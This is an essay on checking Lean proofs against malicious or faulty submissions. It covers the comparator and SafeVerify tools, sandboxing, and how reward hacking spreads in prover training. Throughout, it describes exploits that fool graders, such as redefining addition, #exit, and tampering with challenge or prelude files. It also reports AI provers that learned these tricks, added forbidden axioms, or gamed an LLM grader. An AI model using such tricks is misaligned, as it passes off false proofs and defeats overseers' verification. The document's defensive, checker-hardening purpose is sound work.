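Now let the challenge be the false statement `1 + 0 = 0`, and let the submission contain Rute's two lines, which make the plus sign stand for multiplication. The text of the theorem is the same in both files. The terms, lightly abbreviated, are not:

```
challenge:  @HAdd.hAdd Nat Nat Nat (instHAdd instAddNat) 1 0 = 0
submission: @HAdd.hAdd Nat Nat Nat (instHAdd instNatAdd) 1 0 = 0
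```

A literal comparison finds `instAddNat` in one equation and `instNatAdd` in the other, so the grader rejects the submission. A comparison up to definitional equality takes a little longer. It unfolds both instances and finds that the left side is 1 in the first equation and 0 in the second, so the grader again rejects the submission.

Comparing the types alone would still leave a loophole. Take this challenge:

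```
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n
theorem bar : double 2 = 5 := sorry
```

A submission could define `double n` as 5 for every n and prove `bar` by `rfl`. The type of `bar`, `double 2 = 5`, would be identical in both files because a term refers to a definition only by its name. The grader therefore also has to compare the two definitions of `double`, then the definitions those use, and so on. The Lean Language Reference lists matching definitions among the things a positive verdict from comparator establishes.

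An early version of comparator could miss some changes to the prelude, the file of Lean's most basic definitions. When Joseph Myers asked about such tampering in *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025), Böving conceded that a submission might alter a part of the prelude that its proof used and the challenge didn't, though he thought such an attack unlikely. An altered prelude would matter because the kernel's built-in arithmetic would give wrong answers if, for instance, the name `Nat.add` belonged to another function. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool now always compares the declarations that have special meaning to the kernel, whether or not the challenge mentions them.

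### Keeping the submission away from the judge

A malicious submission might run code during compilation that overwrites the challenge file with an easier theorem, and then prove that theorem. According to its mid-2026 documentation, comparator's defence begins with a Linux sandbox called landrun. Code inside the sandbox can read the whole file system but write only to the system's device directory and the project's build directory.

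comparator compiles the challenge and exports it as text before it compiles the submission. The order presumably matters, since the submission's code can write to the build directory, where the compiled challenge is.

The text export runs in a sandbox too. An .olean file contains memory addresses that Lean follows without checking, so an attacker might craft a file that takes control of the program reading it. If that program were the judge, Böving explained, the attacker might get it to print "accept". In comparator, a separate process reads the file and can only send text to the judge.

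This precaution has already proved useful. Around the start of 2026, someone used a malformed number to get a proof past both lean4checker and SafeVerify, which read .olean files directly. Writing the number out as text turned it into an ordinary one, and the proof no longer type-checked.

The last step, the replay through Lean's kernel, happens inside the judge's own process. Reservoir's page on comparator argues that this does not reduce security, because the worst a proof can do at that point is make the kernel accept something it should reject, and the same exploit would work on a kernel in another process.

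However, the user must ensure that the challenge's imports and the project's build settings are trustworthy, and must not run comparator from a privileged account. Until Linux 7.1 fixes a weakness that affects landrun, the documented setup also runs comparator inside a second command that blocks one kind of connection between processes.

The user must also not have compiled the submission in that environment before, and this rule put people off. In *Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, 2025), Boris Alexeev, who had worked with AI on many Erdős problems, replied that he usually compiled parts of a solution for a long time before it was finished. Chris Henson suggested making a fresh copy of the project. Rute thought the rule guarded against more advanced hacking than AI systems could do at the time, and that comparator was worth running even if the user broke the rule.

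That is sensible for checking one's own proof, but a fresh copy of the project doesn't fully protect against a hostile file. Niels Voss had pointed out months earlier that a Lean file could modify the Lean installation itself, which a new copy of the project would still use, so a clean machine is safer.

SafeVerify leaves all of this to its users. Its documentation suggests compiling in a sandbox and then passing on the .olean files.

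### Problems that ask for an answer

Many competition problems ask for a number or a set along with a proof. In Lean, the challenge then has two gaps:

```
def large : Nat := sorry
theorem large_lt : 37 < large := sorry
```

A solver might define `large` as 38 and prove the inequality with `decide`. The grader cannot require all the definitions to match, because the solver is supposed to change one of them. In October 2025, comparator rejected every submission that changed a definition. It now has a separate list of definitions that the solver may fill in, and for these it checks only the names, types, universe levels, safety markings and axioms.

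That leaves the question of whether the answer is any good. The documentation gives this example:

```
def ChallengeSolution : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ ChallengeSolution := sorry
```

The solver should put `True` or `False` in the first line, but could instead write `RiemannHypothesis`. The theorem would then be trivial, since any statement is equivalent to itself, and comparator would accept it. The documentation therefore requires a further check, possibly by a person, whenever a submission fills in a definition.

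Myers described a way round this for problems whose answer has one standard form, such as a numeral. The organiser writes the answer into the challenge file used for grading and tells solvers what form to use. This doesn't work for problems like Problem 4 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, whose answer has many legitimate forms.

SafeVerify automatically lets a solver change the body of any definition in the challenge that depends on `sorry`. This can allow more changes than the organiser intended. Suppose the organiser leaves `f` for the solver to fill in and provides a finished function `g` that calls `f`. Then `g` also depends on `sorry`, so the solver may rewrite it. To prevent this, the documentation suggests making `g` take a function as an input instead of calling `f`.

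When the missing definition is a program, a correct type doesn't guarantee that the program works. Voss imagined a homework exercise that asks for a program that takes n and returns a prime greater than n. A student could prove indirectly that such a function exists, then use the keyword `partial` to supply one whose type Lean accepts but which runs forever. SafeVerify can reject `partial` definitions for this reason. It doesn't check for `implemented_by`, which swaps in different code when Lean compiles a function, and its documentation recommends searching the source text for such keywords.

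When a benchmark has several gaps, each one also needs a stable name. Reservoir's *lean eval*, which documents a benchmark from Lean's developers, requires authors to name every instance they leave open, because the names Lean generates for unnamed instances can change.

### Same meaning, different type

A strict comparison sometimes rejects a valid proof. Patel (2025), in *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, asked how to check a solution whose author had reordered the file and added lemmas. Eric Wieser warned there that the same text can produce different terms in two files. Lean reuses its automatically generated helpers, so an extra lemma earlier in the file can change the name of the helper that the theorem refers to.

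Definitional equality is more permissive because it unfolds names into their definitions. Myers noted that it can therefore match two statements even when different imports lead Lean to the same instance by different routes. But it still rejects some legitimate proofs. The developers of Seed-Prover used it to compare the prover's final proofs with the original statements, and Zhu, who worked on the prover, reported a few false alarms. For instance, adding `open Classical` at the top of a file can change a statement into one that is not definitionally equal to the original. The team inspected the false alarms by hand.

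Checking for definitional equality can also accept too much. If the task is to give a number, an expression that merely restates the question may pass because it is definitionally equal to the right numeral. A literal comparison accepts only the numeral.

comparator uses the literal comparison, and I think that is right for a final judge. An honest author can usually repair a rejected proof in one line, by restating the theorem as the challenge has it and citing the original. Lean's benchmark has this arrangement built in. Participants write their theorems in a part of the project called `Submission`, and a fixed file connects them to the challenge, as Reservoir shows in the instructions for participants. If the fixed file simply cites the participant's theorem, Lean will accept any statement that is definitionally equal to the required one, and comparator still sees the exact type it expects.

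Patel ran SafeVerify on solutions by three AI models in late 2025. Of the 371 that compiled without a `sorry`, 332 passed. Most of the other 39 had used `native_decide`, which SafeVerify doesn't allow. In one solution to a Putnam problem about pairs of subsets of {1, …, 10}, the entire proof was an exhaustive search by compiled code. One model had also occasionally added axioms after being told not to. Few of these rejections can therefore have been unfair ones caused by trivial differences between types.

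### Universe levels and disproofs

comparator also requires the universe levels of the two theorems to be identical, which causes trouble when a challenge turns out to be false. Olšák (2026), in *Checking disproofs with comparator*, wanted a way to submit a disproof. Böving's answer was to write a second challenge with a "not" in front of the statement. For most problems this works.

It fails for some statements that mention a universe level. Here is one:

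```
theorem t.{u} : ∀ α : Type u, Small.{0} α := sorry
```

The theorem is that every type at level u has the same size as some type at level 0. This is trivially true at u = 0 but false at u = 1, because `Type 0`, the collection of all ordinary types, is itself a type at level 1 and is too big to match any type at level 0. The theorem covers every u, so nobody can prove it. Putting "not" in front gives the claim that the statement fails for every u, which nobody can prove either, because the statement is true at u = 0.

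A disproof has to pick a level, here u = 1, but a Lean statement cannot express "for some level u", so the grader would have to let the solver choose the level. James Hanson thought this would be easy to add to comparator. Böving rejected this and other options, including Olšák's idea of letting challenge authors supply their own tests, such as checking that an answer is a plain numeral. Böving wanted a "yes" from comparator to have one clear meaning.

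### Carneiro's objections

In May 2025, during the discussion of Rute's proposal for a better checker, Mario Carneiro was asked to break SafeVerify. Carneiro said that SafeVerify looked pretty good but trusted the submission's imports. An attacker could put a malformed theorem in a second file and import it, and SafeVerify would never send that theorem to the kernel.

GasStationManager replied that the websites using SafeVerify took a single file from each user, and that file could import only what was already installed. For larger submissions, the grader could replay the user's files and trust a fixed list of libraries such as Mathlib. Carneiro did not object to checking the imports separately, but warned that a Lean file can contain code that runs as soon as another file loads it, so a grader might execute an attacker's program while preparing to check the proof.

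According to its documentation, SafeVerify still replays the submitted file but not its imports. comparator addresses both problems by exporting and replaying the submission with all its dependencies, including Mathlib, and by running any code that executes on loading in the sandbox. Böving reported in October 2025 that checking one Erdős problem took about 20 seconds on a single processor core.

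Carneiro's second objection was that SafeVerify had no formal specification. Its documentation described its behaviour well enough, but nobody had written a precise claim that would imply an accepted theorem is proved. Rute tried to give one on the spot and agreed that one can't talk about correctness without it. The documentation for comparator now lists its assumptions and what follows from them. This is an improvement, but it is written in English, so nobody could verify the program against it.

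The third complaint concerned the `sorry` in the challenge file. Once Lean has recorded `four` with a `sorry`, a submission with access to `four` may prove the theorem by citing it. The axiom audit catches this unless `sorryAx` is on the permitted list.

Carneiro proposed a design that avoids the `sorry`, in which the trusted file gives the statement a name:

```
-- trusted file
def Goal : Prop := 2 + 2 = 4

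-- submission
theorem four : 2 + 2 = 4 := by rfl

-- final check
example : Goal := four
```

On the last line, the kernel checks whether `four` has the type `Goal`, and confirms that it does by unfolding `Goal`. This avoids comparing two separate environments, which Carneiro considered awkward in Lean. Small differences in wording don't matter as long as the statements are definitionally equal.

Rute liked this as a first approximation but doubted that it would suit existing benchmarks, which state their problems as theorems with a `sorry`. Problems that ask for an answer are harder still, because they require bundling the answer and its proof into a single object, which Rute expected to get "really awkward really fast". Carneiro agreed that the design was not great and that it handled universe levels badly.

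The awkward part of the alternative was manageable. The comparator tool exports both files as text and compares the results. Böving said the core of the checker is 176 lines of code, excluding its protective layers.

### What became of Rute's proposal

On May 7, 2025, five days after Zhu explained DeepSeek's false proofs, Rute asked for an official tool that would do what Lewis's autograder and SafeVerify did. By late 2026, comparator met most of that request.

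| Rute's request | comparator in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Check exported proofs with a trusted kernel | Yes, with a choice of several |
| Say which axioms each declaration uses | Partly: it tests the axioms against a list |
| Compare a proof with a reference statement | Yes |
| Let the submission fill in definitions | Yes, but somebody has to judge them |
| Accept existing gaps in a project but no new ones | No |
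| Support from Lean's developers | Yes |
| A specification for people who want to write their own version | An English description |
| A formally verified version | For some of the kernels |

The choice of kernels changed more than any other part of the process during 2026. An early edition of the Lean Language Reference said that comparator used only the official kernel, and by June the reference had added nanoda. The current edition lists five kernels that come with Lean: the official one, nanoda, Lean4Lean, and two verified kernels called con-leche and con-ron. It tells users to check anything possibly malicious with several kernels by running `lake comparator` with the option `--paranoid`. Using several kernels matters because a kernel bug in July let false proofs through comparator too.

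Verifying the kernels doesn't verify the rest of the tool. According to the reference, users still have to assume that comparator's own code is correct, that the sandbox is secure, and that the challenge file has no mistakes.

The unmet request concerns projects whose planned lemmas still have `sorry` in place of a proof. Such a project could declare those lemmas as named axioms and add them to the list of axioms that comparator permits. The grader would then have to check that the submission hasn't changed the axioms' statements.

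Rute also wanted help with proofs that never had a challenge file, and suggested extracting one automatically from the finished project. Böving called this an easy trap, because the file that everyone has to trust would then come from an untrusted source. Extraction is useful, but it is dangerous unless a person reads the extracted file carefully before anything is graded against it.

Comparator used to be hard to install. Rute found the need for Linux and the Go programming language onerous, and Hanson spent an evening dealing with files that mismatched versions of the tools couldn't read. In January 2026 Morrison arranged for every version of Lean to have a matching comparator release, and Reservoir listed 33 of these releases by the autumn. For September 2026 to February 2027, the Lean FRO planned to include comparator in Lean itself and add a simple command, `lake check`, for re-checking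 any project.

Comparator has also become the standard that Rute asked for. In February 2026, Hatfield (2026) described a home-made checker that compiled each proof, searched it for 19 banned words and read the axiom report. Johan Commelin replied that comparator was the recommended way to verify AI-generated proofs. Lean's public benchmark uses it to verify solutions automatically, according to lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*. Anthropic's formalised results on the Riemann zeta function passed comparator in August, according to Lean's timeline.

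People may build faster or more flexible tools from comparator's code, but to protect that status, Böving asked them not to use its name or anything like it.

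## Which checks should be run in training, in benchmarks and on claimed results?

How strict a check should be depends on how many proofs it has to process and how much harm a mistake would do. Comparator took about 20 seconds on one Erdős problem. That delay hardly matters to somebody announcing a theorem, but a training run may produce hundreds of thousands of proofs between updates to the model. Developers can usually run a fast check on every attempt and a strict one on every attempt that passes. A benchmark should apply the strict check to every proof it counts, and a claimed solution of an open problem also needs a person to read the statement.

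### How a rare fault takes over a training run

Because reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely, a checker fault that mathematicians would never run into can come to dominate.

In an example with made-up numbers, a model makes 32 attempts at each of 10,000 hard problems, or 320,000 in all. One honest attempt in 100 is a correct proof, and one attempt in 100,000 contains a trick that the checker always accepts. On average, the model will use the trick about three times in the first round, and the chance that it never does is about 4%.

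Suppose that training simply makes the model imitate its accepted proofs, in the proportions in which they occur. If t is the share of attempts with the trick and h is the success rate of the others, the new share is

t / (t + (1 − t)h).

Each round multiplies the ratio of attempts with the trick to attempts without it by 1/h, which is 100 here. Over three rounds, the share of attempts with the trick rises from 0.001% to 0.1%, then 9%, then 91%.

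Actual training changes a model in smaller steps, so this would take longer. Hard problems are the most vulnerable because few honest attempts at them succeed. If half of the honest attempts succeeded, the ratio of trick attempts to honest ones would only double each round, and the trick would need about 17 rounds to make up half of all attempts.

Spot checks hardly slow this growth. If a strict check examines a random tenth of the accepted proofs and discards the false ones, the ratio still grows 90-fold per round. The ratio shrinks only if checking catches more than 99% of the tricks. Developers could instead penalize the tricks they catch, but if they check only a tenth of the proofs, the penalty would have to be about nine times the reward to offset the tricks they miss.

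### What happened at step 80

In March 2026, *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) described a similar case at the Chinese company Meituan, which was training a Lean prover with 560 billion parameters. Around training step 80, the share of attempts that passed jumped. The reward required the file to compile and the target theorem to keep its definition, but the model could edit everything around the theorem.

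The team repaired the reward, went back to step 80 and resumed training. It then tested both versions of the model on 1,024 training problems:

| Check | Faulty reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles without errors or `sorry` | 1,003 | 715 |
| Also keeps the target theorem | 999 | 702 |
| Also contains none of the known tricks | 286 | 499 |

By the old standard the cheating model looked far better, yet it produced many fewer acceptable proofs.

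The LongCat team sorted the tricks into nine patterns. In one, a local instance makes every natural number divide every other. Rute's two-line example used the same method to turn the plus sign into multiplication. In another, the command `#exit` makes Lean stop reading before it reaches the theorem, so Lean records nothing, as happened with DeepSeek's false proofs.

The repaired reward parses the file into a syntax tree and searches it for such patterns. It was effective, although 203 of the retrained model's 702 proofs still failed it. Some of these may be valid proofs that contain a forbidden construction. Comparing the compiled statements would be a more reliable basis for the reward. Five of the nine patterns alter the statement or something it depends on, and an autograder should catch all five even if nobody has listed them. It should also catch `#exit`, because it looks for the theorem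 by name.

### Rute's four levels and what they cost

In the discussion of a better Lean checker, Rute ranked the ways of checking a Lean proof from fast to thorough:

| Level | Rute's assessment |
|---|---|
| Editor or REPL | Has the most bugs, but is sufficient for the most part |
| Build that reuses stored .olean files | Very reliable, though bugs and metaprogramming can still fool it |
| The same build, followed by lean4checker | A good compromise; fails only if the stored files are wrong or the kernel is unsound |
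| Build and replay of everything from scratch | The gold standard, but slow and expensive, so for occasional use |

This ranking concerns whether recorded proofs are valid. Rute also wanted each level to confirm that the theorem exists, compare its statement with a reference and check its axioms.

Chris Bailey, nanoda's author, objected that a full replay suits the components of a paper or a high-profile claim but not a training loop. Bailey also expected AI developers to put their own needs for speed and cost ahead of any uniform standard.

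The objection is right that replaying everything each time would take too long. Lean's official kernel takes about 34 minutes to replay Mathlib, so doing this after each of 320,000 attempts would take about 20 years on one machine. But Mathlib doesn't change during a training run, so developers can replay it once and then replay only what each new proof adds. Rute thought that such a check might be fast enough for training, and almost as secure as a full replay provided that the model cannot change the stored files.

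*Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) reports times for the fastest level. It compares two systems on 10,000 proofs, using 64 Lean processes on a machine with 72 CPUs. Kimina Lean Server, a widely used checking service, averaged 0.164 seconds per proof, and the paper's own system averaged 0.179 seconds. These averages are presumably the total time divided by the number of proofs, in which case each process spent about 10 seconds on a proof.

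Much of the speed comes from loading Mathlib only once, which saves about 10 seconds per check according to *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (2025). A check in a fresh process has to load Mathlib again, which is one reason developers are reluctant to run one on every attempt.

With these figures one can estimate the cost for the 320,000 attempts in the example, again with 64 processes:

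| What the developers run | Time |
|---|---|
| Kimina on every attempt | 15 hours |
| Comparator on every attempt, at 20 seconds each | 28 hours |
| Comparator only on the 1% that Kimina accepts | 17 minutes |

The strict check therefore adds about 2% to the time the fast check takes. It would nearly double that time if half of the attempts passed, but a model learns less from a problem it solves half the time, and developers can drop such problems. The 20-second figure comes from a single Erdős problem, and other proofs may take much longer.

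Large laboratories also have more processors. *Learning Lean Feedback* cites 640 CPU cores for checking proofs during the training of Kimina-Prover Preview, and thousands for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. It proposes that groups with fewer cores judge candidate proofs with a learned model running on GPUs. This could work well for deciding which proofs to send to Lean first. Using the model's judgments as a reward would be dangerous, because the prover could learn to write proofs that the model accepts but Lean would reject.

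### Strict checks always, or only on surprising proofs?

GasStationManager (2025) started the discussion *A more robust RL pipeline?* about how to train provers when the checker may have faults. In it, Rute proposed that training could use a fast checker, with stricter checks run periodically and on all final results. Ammanamanchi and colleagues want the strictest possible verification in the reward itself, along with a patched version of Lean and an axiom audit.

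Periodic checks can work if the developers act on what they find, as the LongCat team did by going back to step 80. But these checks reveal a trick only after the model has started learning it. A strict check on every accepted proof prevents the trick from being rewarded from the start, so it is the better option when it is practical.

Running strict checks only on surprising proofs requires less checking but probably catches false proofs too late. A sudden jump in the pass rate should be investigated, as should a small model solving problems that a large one can't. But in the example, the first round contains three false proofs among about 3,200 accepted ones, too few to notice from the pass rate.

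GasStationManager suggested mixing false statements into the training problems as "canaries". If the checker accepts a proof of one, the checker has a fault. A variant includes both a statement and its negation and raises an alarm if the model proves both. Suppose that 1% of the attempts in the example are on canaries and that the model uses its trick on them as often as on other problems. The chance of an alarm is then 3% in the first round and 96% in the second, when the trick still accounts for only one attempt in a thousand.

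Rute doubted that a model would treat canaries like other problems, since it may not try to prove something blatantly false. Subtly false statements would be better. GasStationManager worried that if developers throw away every model the canaries catch, they may end up selecting models that avoid the canaries.

Developers can also test the checker before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) does this for programming and tool-use rewards by feeding the reward checker many inputs designed to expose faults. A Lean team already has plenty of test cases: DeepSeek's vanishing theorem, Rute's plus sign, the nine LongCat patterns and the false proofs in the Lean Kernel Arena.

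### What developers and benchmarks do

Many teams use Kimina Lean Server for the fast check. It keeps a pool of Lean processes ready. According to Vamshi and Yang (2026) in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, it reports whether a proof compiled, the error messages and any use of `sorry`. These reports don't include a comparison with a trusted statement.

Vamshi and Yang measured how many invalid proofs such a check can miss. They ran DeepSeek's 7B model on PutnamBench, scored its attempts with Kimina, and then audited the axioms of every proof that had compiled. With 128 attempts per problem, the audit removed 8 proofs from ordinary sampling and 19 from a tree search that spends more attempts on promising plans. With 32 attempts, it removed 4 and 11. All of these proofs had passed the usual search for `sorry` but depended on `sorryAx`. Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the higher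 numbers to the tree search, and two comparisons with one model would be weak evidence that it was the cause. These proofs were still passing more than a year after the forum had explained DeepSeek's false proofs, so anyone who still scores that model by compilation alone will count invalid proofs as valid.

Other recent systems separate the check that guides the search from the check that decides the result. Harmonic's *Aristotle* (2025) searches through a REPL, then writes the finished proof to a self-contained file and runs Lean on it to look for kernel errors and list the axioms it uses. Its REPL can also check that the terms produced by tactics have the right types. That type check would probably have exposed the mismatched `bound` proofs behind the 99.83% score much earlier.

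*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses Kimina during the search but accepts a result only after verifying the complete file afresh. For one group of tasks, a separate grader also confirms that the submission proves every required theorem without forbidden axioms. *LeanFlow* (2026) also uses its cached checks only as feedback, but its final test is an ordinary Lean build, which a file that redefines the plus sign would pass.

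Axiom Math offers a checking service that matches Kimina's throughput, according to *AXLE* (2026). Its proof check compares a proof with a formal statement and a list of allowed axioms, according to the documentation, *verify proof*. Users can also use a name pattern to allow all native-evaluation axioms for a theorem, but the documentation advises against this for untrusted code.

| System or benchmark | Strict check it documents |
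|---|---|
| Kimina Lean Server | None beyond compilation and `sorry` detection in Vamshi and Yang's description |
| Seed-Prover | Comparison with the original statement up to definitional equality |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover | Syntax-tree comparison and a search for nine kinds of trick |
| Aristotle | Fresh run of the finished file, with kernel errors and axioms |
| Axiom Math | Statement comparison and a list of allowed axioms |
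| PutnamBench | SafeVerify on DeepSeek's 49 proofs, plus a review of their statements |
| lean-eval | Comparator on every submission |

Of these, lean-eval has the most convincing setup because participants don't run the final check. Axiom Prover was first on its leaderboard in November 2026, with 264 solved problems. The leaderboard also links to proofs that are public, so others can repeat the check.

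Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend comparator but write that it doesn't address the `apply?` bug. That claim seems mistaken, since comparator looks for the theorem by name.

Benchmark maintainers also need to decide in advance whether to allow `native_decide`. GasStationManager ran SafeVerify on Kimina-Prover's miniF2F solutions and found that 11 used it, while all the others passed. Harmonic's solutions to problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad also used it. Kim Morrison reviewed those uses by hand and considered them fine, if a bit scary, because they made the compiled program report internal errors. A rule set beforehand would have made that review unnecessary.

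### Can language models read the proofs instead?

On May 24, 2025, GasStationManager gave DeepSeek's false miniF2F proof to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, neither of which had access to Lean. Both models flagged the proof as invalid because `apply?` doesn't prove the goal.

Later in the thread, GasStationManager gave both models a valid DeepSeek proof that exactly 11 numbers below 1,000 have three divisors. Both rejected it because they couldn't follow its long chains of tactics, so they did no better on these two proofs than a reader that rejected everything.

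The models' reasons were unreliable too. Thomas Zhu found that o3 had reported several type errors that didn't exist. Opus 4 had missed that the exponent 1/m in the false proof uses division of natural numbers, and o3 had mistaken 1/m for a real number. Natural-number division makes the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means false as written. For m = 2, the exponent rounds down to 0, so for two zeros the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 1.

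GasStationManager later tried a few more proofs and found that both models generally understood them. When asked to judge only the intermediate statements, and not the tactics, the models said the sketches of both proofs were correct. They therefore approved the false proof's inequality, which fails for two zeros. They had presumably recognised a famous theorem and not read the exponent closely.

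The trial is small and the models are now old. Newer ones would surely follow the tactics better, and in July 2026 Claude identified Kumar's "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture as a cheat. But a language model is also a poor choice of judge during training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), researchers used a small model to grade answers to mathematics problems. After about 450 training iterations, the model being trained had learned to earn rewards with a single character such as `{` or long stretches of gibberish.

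Language models are more useful for flagging suspicious lines in proofs that have passed every formal check. A person can then decide whether each flagged line is a real problem.

### Claimed solutions of open problems

The Lean Language Reference bases its advice on whether a proof is an honest attempt, which may contain mistakes, or possibly malicious. For honest proofs, the blue check marks are enough in everyday work, along with an axiom report to find gaps in earlier lemmas. It treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious regardless of intent, which makes sense because training can produce the same exploit a dishonest person would write.

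For malicious proofs, the manual recommends comparator. One edition said this should be needed only in high-risk cases, such as proof marketplaces and competitions with large prizes. That restriction is hard to reconcile with the manual's definition of malicious proofs, which includes unreviewed AI proofs, because people were producing those every day by late 2026. The current advice, to check anything possibly malicious with several kernels, fits the definition better.

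The mathematician Terence Tao gave similar advice in a February 2026 post, just before the organisers of the First Proof challenge published their solutions to ten research problems. He wrote that Lean can provide extremely high confidence, but a Lean certificate may be worthless if an AI wrote it without supervision from a Lean expert. The certificate may contain extra axioms or malicious metaprogramming, or a subtle error in the statement may let the model prove it on a technicality. The risk is greater if an AI also wrote the statement. Tao refers readers to the Erdős problems website's guidance on AI-generated proofs, much of which he thinks applies to other problems.

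Boris Alexeev considers wrong statements the biggest danger when nobody is trying to cheat. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`. It points out that Mathlib contains statements of several famous theorems and conjectures, which its maintainers have checked. Someone who claims to have proved one of these should prove Mathlib's version.

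For other problems, somebody has to write a challenge file. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, wanted such files to import nothing outside Mathlib, so that everybody agrees on the target. Rute would sometimes accept an extra axiom, such as an important earlier result that is too hard to formalise, but thought that every axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". In the same discussion, Timothy Chow asked people to state what kind of adversary they want to guard against. A government with almost unlimited resources calls for different precautions than an AI model that is good at finding subtle bugs.

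A kernel cannot check whether a problem is still open. Hatfield's benchmark covered 297 formal statements labelled as unsolved conjectures, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash appeared to solve Green's Problem 24 in 178 seconds. Paul Lezeau pointed out that the theorem was only a trivial upper bound, already in the literature, that someone had mislabelled as open. Hatfield agreed to withdraw the claim.

Developers should also state the number of attempts when they announce a result, but they seldom do. If one attempt in a million exploits a fault in the checker, and the model cannot find a valid proof, a million attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. *FrontierMath Erdős* cites a 2026 lecture in which Tao complained about undisclosed failures, costs and human help. All 68 problems in the benchmark were open in August 2026, and people or AI systems have since solved 17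 (Epoch AI, 2026). Epoch AI's page for the benchmark gives more detail than most announcements. For solutions from Epoch AI's own attempts, it names the model and the date, and links to the Lean proof and the full transcript where they are public.

Two major results from the second half of 2026 come with different evidence. Anthropic's results on the Riemann zeta function passed comparator, which, among other checks, compares a submission with a challenge file. For OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, the evidence is the Lean version and the Lean Kernel Arena's test of what is presumably the same proof. In that test, the official kernel and nanoda accept the proof, but Lean4Lean rejects it. Acceptance by two kernels is good evidence that the proof is valid, but experts still have to read the formal statement, as they do for Anthropic's challenge file.

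### Checklists

For training:

- Before starting, feed the checker known false proofs and make sure that it rejects them.
- Run a fast check on every attempt. If an attempt passes, find the theorem by name, compare its statement, check its axioms against a fixed list and replay the new declarations.
- Replay the library once and store it where the model cannot change it.
- Include some subtly false statements, give no reward for them, and stop training if the checker accepts a proof of one.
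- Keep earlier versions of the model so that training can resume from before a trick appeared.

For benchmarks:

- Test the statements for counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses, and say which version of the benchmark you used.
- Run comparator with at least two current kernels on every proof that counts. The sample settings in Reservoir's documentation leave nanoda off.
- Decide in advance whether to allow `native_decide`.
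- Publish the proofs, or give them to the benchmark's maintainer to check.

For claimed results:

- Use Mathlib's statement if there is one. Otherwise, have someone independent of the prover write the challenge file.
- Ask experts to read the statement with its definitions and to confirm that the problem is open.
- Run comparator on a clean machine with several up-to-date kernels, and have a person investigate any disagreement.
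- Publish the challenge file, the proof, the axioms, the versions of Lean and the kernels, and the number of attempts.
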